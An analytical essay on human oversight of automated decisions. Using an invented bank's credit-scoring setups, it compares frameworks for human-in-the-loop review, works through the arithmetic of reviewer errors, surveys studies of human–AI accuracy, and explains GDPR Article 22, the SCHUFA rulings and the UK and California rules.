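The words "in principle" make the test difficult to apply. The officer in Setup B could in principle ignore the score, study the whole file and reach an independent view. But with 57.6 seconds per case, the officer will probably start from the score and look for a reason to depart from it. Baum and Laux accept that independence comes in degrees and leave its measurement to empirical research. A bank therefore can't tell from its process diagram how independent its officers are, and the degree may differ from one officer to another.

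This dimension also complicates Chiodo and colleagues' preference for involved interaction. Baum and Laux observe that machine-shaped judgment arises most naturally from sustained engagement with a system. In Setup C, the system chooses the questions, and after a few hundred cases the officer may stop thinking about anything the system doesn't ask about. The design that gives the officer the most influence over a decision could then make them less useful as an independent check on it. Neither paper measures the size of this effect.

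### The bank's setups under both schemes

The table applies both schemes to the bank. It assumes that Setup C waits for the officer's answers. If the system filled in a standard answer after a minute, the officer would count as a switch, even though the real queries stayed the same.

| Setup | If the officer does nothing | Gate or switch | Real-query class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The case stays undecided | Gate | Trivial monitoring |
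| B | The bank makes no decision | Gate | Endpoint action |
| C | The assessment waits | Gate | Involved interaction |
| D | The system's decision takes effect after 24 hours | Synchronous switch | Endpoint action |
| E, for one application | The decision has already taken effect | Neither | Human out of the loop |
| E, for a year of lending | The system continues unchanged | Asynchronous switch | Involved interaction |

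The two papers seem to contradict each other on Setup A. Chiodo and colleagues treat trivial monitoring as a kind of human on the loop, but under Baum and Laux's definition the officer in Setup A is in the loop, because no decision takes effect until the officer releases it.

Part of the disagreement is about stopping, which Chiodo and colleagues don't count as a real query. Baum and Laux are concerned with whether an output takes effect at all, and for that purpose withholding a release matters as much as changing a figure.

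The schemes also differ in how they treat a human who doesn't respond. In computability theory, an oracle always answers, so the computation tree has no branch for an officer who doesn't. A system that waits for "release" can therefore have the same tree as one that proceeds unless the officer says "stop". Both are trivial monitoring, but the officer is a gate only in the system that waits. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that drove itself while an employee sat ready to intervene. That employee was a switch, so "on the loop" describes the employee's job better than the officer's job in Setup A.

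Both labels for Setup A are therefore correct, because the officer controls whether an action happens but not what the action is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for AI agents. Its "user confirmation" option lets the user approve a proposed action, while its "return of control" option lets the user modify the action's parameters or add context first. Both options are gates, and a company using either could truthfully claim that a human approves every action.

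The gate-and-switch test is suited to planning for a reviewer who is absent, slow or overloaded. Looking for real queries helps establish what a reviewer can achieve once they act. For example, a hospital needs the gate-and-switch test to decide what an infusion pump should do if the nurse doesn't respond, but it needs to look for a real query to find out whether the nurse can alter the dose.

Someone investigating wrongful refusals at the bank would need to know both whether a refusal can go out without the officer and whether the officer can overturn it. In Setup A, the refusal can't go out without the officer, but the officer can't approve the loan instead. In Setup B, the refusal also needs the officer, who can approve the loan instead. In Setup D, it goes out if the officer does nothing, though the officer has a day to reverse it. In Setup E, it goes out at once, and the officer can't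 reverse it for that applicant.

Neither scheme shows whether the officer will notice that the refusal is wrong. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person in the switch role may protect people better than one in the gate role who approves everything, and they interpret the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires as a switch role.

### Where the process begins and ends

Like the count of real queries, the result of the gate-and-switch test depends on which process one examines. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes. The driver is a gate for lane changes. The car also chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can overrule it, so the driver is a synchronous switch for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes by itself, too quickly for the driver to intervene, but if the driver can adjust the braking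 system's sensitivity beforehand, they are an anticipatory switch for braking. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether this car has a human in the loop without specifying the decision.

The same is true of Setup B. If the process ends with the loan decision, the officer is a gate. If it ends with the score, the officer has no part in it, because the system finishes before the officer sees anything.

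An organisation could exploit this. Suppose a manager at the bank presses a button once a month to start the system, which then decides all 10,000 applications. No applicant would get a decision without that click, so a process that begins with it has a human gate, even though the manager hasn't looked at any applications. Requiring only that the human be necessary is therefore a weak test. A sensible assessment of individual decisions would begin when the system starts work on one person's application and end when the decision affects that person, which excludes the click. Looking for real queries would also expose the problem, because the manager's only choice is whether to run the system.

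One person may hold several roles even when the boundaries are clear. The car's driver is a gate when choosing the destination and a switch when ready to take over. The bank's managers might also ask the officer in Setup B to audit a weekly sample of decisions, including the officer's own. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps run a process may lack the distance to oversee it. They suggest having an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the system to show where the officer's judgments depart from an independent benchmark. They don't expect either measure to remove the conflict entirely. The invented bank has only one credit officer, so an independent auditor would have to come from outside the credit desk.

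## Calculating how many errors a reviewer removes or adds

An officer who can overturn a wrong refusal can also overturn a correct one. Whether review improves the bank's decisions depends on how often the officer does each, and on how many wrong decisions the system makes.

### The error rate after review

The calculation needs three rates. The system's error rate, e, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, w, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. After review, the remaining errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer created:

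error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

The system in Setup B produces only a score, so its "output" here means the decision the bank's threshold rule would have made from that score.

At the invented bank, the system gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Suppose the officer has a detection rate of 30% and a false override rate of 2%. The officer corrects 150 of the 500 errors but wrongly overrides 190 of the 9,500 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 540 wrong decisions, 40 more than without the officer. If the false override rate were 1%, the officer would wrongly override only 95 correct decisions, and the total number of wrong decisions would fall to 445.

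A rate of 2% looks harmless beside one of 30%, but it applies to nineteen times as many cases. Review lowers the error rate only if ed is greater than (1 − e)w, or

d/w > (1 − e)/e.

For the bank, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The officer who spoils 2% of correct decisions has a ratio of 15, and the officer who spoils 1% has a ratio of 30.

The change in accuracy can also be calculated from the overrides alone. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which concerns methods that override a majority vote and not human reviewers, multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that correct a wrong answer minus the share that make a right answer wrong. The bank's first officer overrides 340 decisions, or 3.4%. About 44% of these overrides correct an error and 56% introduce one, so accuracy changes by 3.4% × (44% − 56%), a loss of 0.4 percentage points, which is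 the same 40 decisions as before.

With two possible decisions, review therefore reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The bank can check this by reopening 340 files instead of 10,000, although it won't learn how many errors the officer missed. In Setup C, which has three possible outcomes, an override may also replace one wrong decision with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged.

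### When some errors cost more than others

Suppose most of the system's mistakes are loans to people who can't repay, while most of the officer's are refusals of people who could. If a missed error costs the bank ten times as much as a false override, the system's 500 errors cost 5,000 units without review. With the first officer, 350 missed errors cost 3,500 units and 190 false overrides cost 190, or 3,690 in total. Review therefore raises the number of errors by 8% but lowers their cost by 26%.

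To include costs in the condition, we multiply the right-hand side by the cost of a false override divided by the cost of a missed error. At the bank, this lowers the required ratio from 19 to 1.9, which even a fairly careless officer could reach.

The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, and a bank could choose them to make its review look good. A wrongly refused applicant is just as badly off whether the system or the officer made the mistake. It makes sense to weight a wrongful loan differently from a wrongful refusal, but not to give a wrongful refusal less weight because a human caused it.

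*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds a possible discount of this kind in EU law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make reviewers aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output despite evidence against it. The paper suggests that focusing only on this bias could amount to a choice to tolerate human errors as long as they don't shift power to AI systems. It warns that providers may then have an incentive to design systems that encourage reviewers to overcorrect.

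### Why a more accurate system is harder to improve

The required ratio rises steeply as the system improves. The table shows the results for an officer who always detects 30% of errors, with all errors counted equally.

| System's error rate | d/w must exceed | Highest false override rate at which review still helps | Errors in 10,000 before review | Errors after review if w = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
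| 20% | 4 | 7.5% | 2,000 | 1,480 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% | 1,000 | 790 |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% | 500 | 445 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% | 100 | 169 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.03% | 10 | about 107 |

The same officer can improve a mediocre system and make a good one worse. This officer removes more errors than they add only when the system's error rate is above w/(d + w), which is about 3.2%. Of the fraud findings that Michigan's system made on its own, 93% were wrong, so even a reviewer who decided each one by tossing a coin would have improved the results.

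The table probably overstates the officer's performance, because it holds the detection rate constant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so d may fall as errors become rarer. It also warns against judging a system by its error rate alone. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. At the bank, the same changes would mean 30,000 applications a month and 750 errors, and a single officer would have 19.2 seconds per case.

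However, e is the error rate among the cases the reviewer sees. Suppose 300 of the system's 500 errors are among the 2,000 applications closest to the approval threshold. The error rate in that group is 15%, so the required ratio is only 5.7. If the first officer reviewed just these cases, at the same rates as before, they would correct 90 errors and create 34, leaving the bank with 444 wrong decisions instead of 540. Reviewing fewer cases could therefore improve the result, even without any benefit from the extra time the officer would have for each one.

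### Telling errors apart and being willing to override

A bank that is unhappy with its officer's results might ask the officer to be more or less critical. Predicting the effect is easier if we separate how well the officer can recognise errors from how readily the officer acts on a suspicion. Signal detection theory, long used in radar research and medical diagnosis, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight.

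The signal is an error in the system's output. Each file gives the officer a weak or strong impression that the system's decision is wrong. Wrong decisions give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from right and wrong decisions overlap, because a good applicant with untidy payslips can look worse than a bad one with tidy payslips. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the average impressions for right and wrong decisions. The *criterion* is how strong the impression must be before the officer overrides the system.

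Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The hit rate H equals the reviewer's detection rate d, and the false alarm rate F equals w. Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the first officer, Z(30%) = −0.52 and Z(2%) = −2.05, so sensitivity is 1.53.

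The next table compares three officers with that same sensitivity. They recognise errors equally well but need different amounts of evidence before they act.

| Officer | d | w | Overrides | Errors after review | Cost if a missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 13% | 0.4% | 103 | 473 | 4,388 |
| The first officer | 30% | 2% | 340 | 540 | 3,690 |
| Ready to override | 60% | 10% | 1,250 | 1,150 | 2,950 |

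If the bank only counts errors, the reluctant officer is the best of the three and the only one who improves on the system. If it uses the weights, the officer who overrides 1,250 decisions is the best. Telling an officer to be more critical would move them down the table, which the bank may or may not want, but it wouldn't make them a better judge of applications. They would need better evidence or more skill at reading it. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely, and whether the person can notice them. An officer who sees only a score has very few cues to notice.

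The override rate alone is not enough to determine a reviewer's sensitivity or criterion. Suppose three officers each override 340 decisions. The first leaves the bank with 540 errors. The second is always right and leaves 160. The third picks files at random, corrects 17 errors, creates 323 and leaves 806.

Langer and colleagues note that someone must choose a standard of fairness before applying the theory to unfair outputs, because without one there is no fact about which outputs are errors. Two auditors with different standards could therefore calculate different detection rates for the same officer's work, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

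Benk and Miller's own experiment shows how a change in the criterion can go unnoticed. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups. But those who got recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those without help, while those who only explored the evidence did not. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but were no less prone to the shift.

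That experiment shows that an organisation can change the kind of errors its staff make while its reported accuracy stays the same. It doesn't show that recommendations make people override more or less often, because the signal was a theme in the words, not an error by the AI.

### How much of the outcome depends on the reviewer

An organisation may also want to know how far its decisions depend on the reviewer at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits:

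H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define the human's share as the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the system's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty about that decision:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision. In the general model, Y is everything the system has measured, inferred and selected. When the system only classifies cases and a person then decides, Y is the classification.

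Suppose the bank's system would approve half of all applications and refuse half, and the officer's action matches the system's output 95% of the time, for approvals and refusals alike. The final decisions are also evenly split, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the system's output can predict the final decision correctly 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

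The officer's share is therefore 0.29, which is much larger than the 5% of cases in which the officer departs from the system, because a rare departure is hard to predict and so carries a lot of information.

An officer who ignores the system and tosses a coin for each application gets a share of 1, the maximum, because the system's output doesn't help predict the decision. That officer gets about 5,000 of the 10,000 applications wrong. An officer who reverses every one of the system's decisions gets a share of 0, because the officer's decision can always be predicted from the system's output, and gets 9,500 wrong. The three officers with 340 overrides each would all get a share of about 0.21 if their overrides fell equally on approvals and refusals, even though they leave the bank with 160, 540 and 806 errors.

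The measure therefore shows how much the officer contributes to the outcome beyond what the system's output predicts, but not whether that contribution improves the outcome. It also doesn't measure effort or independent thought. An officer who studies every file without looking at the score, and agrees with the system each time, gets the same 0 as one who follows the system without opening a file. Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility, and distinguish it from moral responsibility and legal liability.

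A low share can be a sign of good judgment, because a rational operator defers to a much better system. Similarly, an officer with a poor d/w ratio would do best to leave an accurate system alone. Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, where an operator makes the final decision. They assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how reliable the system is and has some information of their own. When the system's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, the operator's share fell below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. When the two sensitivities were equal and high, the share was 40% to 60%.

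The operator's share also rose when the operator and designers disagreed about how bad each kind of error was, because the operator then had a reason to depart from recommendations based on the designers' priorities. With a system three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share rose from under 10% when the operator and designers used similar criteria to between 40% and 50% when their criteria differed more than tenfold.

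The model gives the same result whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, as long as the operator makes the same choices in both cases. Setups B and D could get identical results because the formula has no term for an officer who is too slow. The model also requires the officer's and system's behaviour to stay stable over time, so the bank couldn't sensibly combine data from a new officer's first and twelfth months, or perhaps even from a morning when the officer is fresh and an afternoon when the officer is tired.

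Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that an average does not apply to a single disputed refusal either, and they offer two other measures for such cases. One compares the probabilities a rational person would assign using all the information with those the same person would assign using only the system's information or only the human's. Suppose an applicant's estimated risk of default is 20% based on the system's information, 60% based on the officer's, and 50% based on all the information. The combined estimate is much closer to the officer's, and the human share is about 0.76.

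The other measure scores how reasonable the chosen action was. It divides the exponential of that action's expected value by the exponential of the best action's expected value. If refusing an applicant was worth one unit less than lending, the refusal scores e⁻¹, or 0.37 (here e is the mathematical constant, not the error rate). But if the bank expressed the same values in units a tenth of the size, the gap would be ten units and the score would be about 0.00005. An investigator could therefore make the same mistake look understandable or absurd by choosing the unit, so any such score needs an agreed scale.

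### What studies of combined accuracy have found

The formula compares reviewed decisions with what the system would have done alone. Many studies instead compare people who have AI help with people who don't. This is the right comparison for a court that must have a human judge, but it can't show whether the human improves on the AI.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment compared results with and without human changes, and found that the option to adjust recommendations lowered accuracy slightly. Predictions of how students would rank in a maths test were off by an average of 17.4 percentiles when people had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and 18.0 when they could adjust it. People adjusted 60% of the recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles out and 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst ones. They had no information that the algorithm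 lacked and no feedback on their results, so they had little basis for telling which recommendations were wrong.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations. On average, combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

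One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When classifying bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

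Human involvement clearly improved the outcome in the bird case, but the threshold for improvement was low. With an AI that is wrong 27% of the time, d/w only has to exceed 2.7, compared with 19 at the bank. People whose d/w was well above 2.7 might still make the bank's system worse.

The 2024 average may also depend on the older studies in the meta-analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the same data and found better combined results where participants got both feedback on outcomes and explanations from the AI.

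The loss also appears in newer work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. Combinations did better where humans and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding was exploratory. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

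Help from an AI can still make human review more accurate and faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a court may rule against a defendant who hasn't responded to a claim. Compared with unaided reviewers, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher, and the time per case was 12.8 seconds, or about 26%, shorter. The reported percentages imply that unaided accuracy was roughly 88%. The reviewers were checking court cases rather than an AI's decisions. The result is encouraging for courts that need a human reviewer, but it isn't evidence that the reviewers outperformed the assistant.

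*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an alternative to giving people AI advice, in which a human and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The study used more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, to calculate how this procedure would have performed. In all ten datasets, it would have been more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It would have needed a second human judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

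The gain arose because people were reluctant to take good advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people who received its advice adopted it only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. If adopting correct advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm, these pooled figures give a sensitivity of roughly 0.4, far below the invented officer's 1.53. Tiebreakers, who didn't know the AI's answer, chose the same answer in 71% of the disagreements in which the AI was right.

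But the tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of the disagreements in which it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An organisation that employs reviewers mainly to catch the system's errors, and weighs missed errors heavily, could reasonably prefer ordinary advice despite its lower overall accuracy.

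The procedure also wouldn't guarantee an improvement at the bank. Suppose two officers each judge 80% of applications correctly, and their errors are independent of each other and of the system's errors. They would correct a wrong output when both were right, which happens 64% of the time, and spoil a correct one when both were wrong, which happens 4% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 16, still below the required 19, so the bank would end up with 560 errors instead of 500. If each officer were 85% accurate, the ratio would be about 32 and the errors would fall to about 353. Real officers would probably do worse, because the files that mislead one officer often mislead the other.

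## Checking whether a decision still counts as automated in law

Laws in the EU, the UK and California give people extra rights when a decision about them is automated, so it matters to applicants whether a bank's officer took part in the decision. If the officer signs every refusal unread, a court could treat those refusals as fully automated, even though the bank's accuracy is unchanged. An officer who wrongly overrides 190 correct decisions a month has plainly taken part, despite making the bank less accurate.

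### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 applies when three conditions hold: there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so a refusal at the invented bank meets the third condition, but it is harder to determine whether the refusal rests "solely" on automated processing.

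The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although the article is worded like a right that a person has to claim. The court gave this interpretation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The bank would probably argue that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, but that argument is harder to make because it already employs someone who could decide.

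An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

A person who takes part before the decision can take it outside Article 22 altogether, but if someone steps in only afterwards, at the applicant's request, that is a safeguard and the decision still counts as automated. So if the bank refuses people automatically and lets each of them appeal to the officer, it still needs one of the three exceptions.

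### The regulators' test for a real reviewer

The GDPR doesn't define how much human involvement is enough. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, set out a test in guidelines last revised in February 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the usual starting point.

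Authority and competence are separate requirements. A junior employee may understand that a score is wrong but need a manager's permission to depart from it, while a senior manager may have full authority but not know what the score means. Kaczmarczyk (2026), in the Polish law article *Iluzja kontroli* ("The illusion of control"), cites the guidelines for the same two abilities, understanding the result and being able to change it. She argues that without more detailed criteria, organisations can comply with minimal and often symbolic human involvement.

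A reviewer's power to intervene isn't enough if they don't use it. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, emphasizes whether a person with genuine decision-making authority actually intervenes, rather than whether they may. This can't mean that the reviewer has to disagree with the system. A loan officer who studies a file, considers approving the loan and then refuses it has made a decision, even if the system also recommended refusal. But the bank's records may look identical when the officer has accepted the recommendation without studying the file.

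### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment commitments. In 2018, a woman called OQ in the court papers applied for a loan, and the bank refused her after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its partners made the decisions.

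The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in her protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had calculated the score and the bank generally wouldn't know. It therefore asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

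The CJEU found that all three conditions were met. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The calculation was automated profiling, which satisfied the second condition. For the third, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score is insufficient. It concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

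The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. That depended on whether a provision of German data protection law validly authorised the scoring, which would bring it under the second exception. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, noting that court's serious doubts about the provision. If the provision turned out to be incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis and would be in breach of the prohibition.

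The Wiesbaden court gave its judgment on 19 November 2025. According to PPC Land's news report *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, OQ had wanted to borrow 5,000 euros from the lender TeamBank. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no negative payment entries for her.

TeamBank argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside checks on income and debts, but the court held that Article 22 still applied. SCHUFA had built a special scoring model for this loan product, and the court reasoned that a lender wouldn't need one unless the results had a real influence on its decisions. So a bank can't count on avoiding Article 22 just because its staff also check other factors.

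The court found that SCHUFA had breached OQ's right of access. SCHUFA did not have to reveal its formula, but it had to explain which of her data it had used, rank them by their influence on the score and describe how changing them would have changed the score. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), a chamber of commerce newsletter that summarises the court's press release, also describes a failure to give adequate information. The judgment requires the commissioner to take action against SCHUFA but lets the commissioner choose how.

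### Whether the bank "slipped back" to trivial monitoring

Chiodo and colleagues treat SCHUFA as a case of failed human review. In their account, the bank was "the human" and should have used the score as one input to its own judgment. Instead, it deferred to the score completely and so reverted to trivial monitoring. They conclude that SCHUFA violated Article 22 and could have avoided the violation with an involved interaction.

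A company can't escape Article 22 just because someone else formally makes the final decision. But the CJEU did not examine how any bank employee reviewed OQ's application. When it considered whether the decision was solely automated, it looked at SCHUFA's calculation, which involved no human reviewer. The bank's reliance on the score mattered only to the third condition, because it showed how seriously the score affected OQ. The CJEU therefore didn't rule that the bank's review was trivial, or that the bank's own refusal was an automated decision.

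The claim that SCHUFA violated Article 22 also goes further than the rulings. The CJEU left that question open, and the breach reported from Wiesbaden concerns OQ's right to an explanation. That right applied because SCHUFA had made an automated decision, whether or not the decision was lawful.

Chiodo and colleagues propose a plausible but untested remedy. They suggest that the bank could have answered questions from the system during the score's calculation, which might then no longer have been solely automated. However, the bank could have answered ten such questions and still refused everyone with a low score. A bank employee who weighed the score against other evidence would have reduced the bank's reliance on it. Chiodo and colleagues accept that this simpler role would have avoided a violation if the bank had properly kept to it.

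SCHUFA is also harder to apply to the invented bank because the CJEU was worried about a gap that arises when three parties are involved. If the bank runs its own scoring system, it controls both the score and the decision, so an applicant can ask it to explain both. A court might then treat the score as a preparatory step and concentrate on what the officer did. If an outside company supplies the scores, the facts are much closer to SCHUFA. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that organisations use to prepare decisions. The court's reasoning may therefore apply well beyond credit.

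### How much reliance is too much

No court has set a percentage. Tagesspiegel's *Automatisierte Entscheidung unzulässig* reports that, after the 2023 judgment, SCHUFA said most of its customers had told it that its scores were important but not usually decisive on their own. If that is true of a particular lender, SCHUFA's score for that lender may fall outside Article 22. A credit agency's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers use its scores, which it may not be able to observe.

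The German ruling *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) decided against treating a score as an automated decision, and it shows where the limit might lie. According to its published summary, a score counts as an automated decision only if the third party's choice depends decisively on it. A possibility or abstract danger of influence is not enough.

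On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on how consumers can prove that a decision depended on their SCHUFA score. Four consumers had asked SCHUFA in 2023 to explain how it had calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden had partly agreed with them. The Federal Court of Justice set those parts of the rulings aside because the Dresden court hadn't established how far the scores had influenced actual contracts, but it also made such claims easier to prove. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* reports that a consumer only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court will then presume that the decision depended substantially on the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this.

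In the Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, Martin Baumann of the privacy organisation noyb said the ruling gave consumers no reason to celebrate, because they must show serious harm before they can enforce their right to information. The criticism has some force, since a person who wants to correct a bad score before applying for a mortgage cannot yet point to a refusal as evidence of harm. A reform of German data protection law should help from 20 November 2026. According to inSüdthüringen's *Bundesgerichtshof*, credit agencies will have to disclose, on request, the past twelve months' scores, the data behind them and the criteria that influenced them most.

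Suppose that 3,000 of the invented bank's 10,000 applications that month score below the threshold and the officer refuses 2,940 of them, or 98%. That resembles the "almost all cases" finding in SCHUFA. But the figure doesn't prove that the officer relied on the scores, since an officer who never saw them might refuse most of the same people. The bank would need other evidence, such as notes in which the officer recorded facts not used in the score, or a sample of files that another officer judges without the score.

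### The Amsterdam rulings on drivers' accounts

SCHUFA left open what a company's own reviewers must do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had addressed that question more directly in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that the closures weren't automated because employees on a specialist risk team had decided on them. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

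The appeal court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had. In related rulings the same day, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them.

The Uber ruling is a better precedent than SCHUFA for a bank that employs a reviewer. Uber could not show that the team it named as reviewers had really judged the cases. A bank that could produce only a job description and a log of clicks would be in a similar position. But the Uber ruling is a national one about particular drivers, and courts in other EU countries don't have to follow it.

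In a later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU held that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*. The ruling strengthens the rights of people who face automated decisions, but it doesn't set a standard for how thorough a human review must be for a decision not to count as automated.

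### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

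The phrase "in the taking of the decision" suggests that an audit after the event won't count as meaningful involvement. The reference to profiling also makes Setup B more likely to count as automated, since credit scoring is profiling and the officer may have little else to base the decision on. But the Act doesn't specify how much profiling is too much, and it allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

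The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, published guidance in 2025, before the new provisions took effect. According to Chiodo and colleagues, it advises organisations to make sure that a human weighs up and interprets the system's output before applying it to anyone. They read this as requiring at least an endpoint action. The guidance is stricter in one respect, because two working buttons are enough for an endpoint action even if the officer doesn't weigh the output.

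Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU, so an unread refusal that would be unlawful in Dublin could be lawful in London. A UK bank can generally make significant automated decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions, as long as it avoids sensitive data and provides safeguards. These include informing applicants and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

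### The California test

California has the most concrete definition of the three. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology require a human reviewer to do three things:

- know how to interpret and use the system's output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

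If the reviewer doesn't meet all three conditions, the business counts as having used the technology without human involvement. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. These include giving notice before use and, in many cases, letting people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

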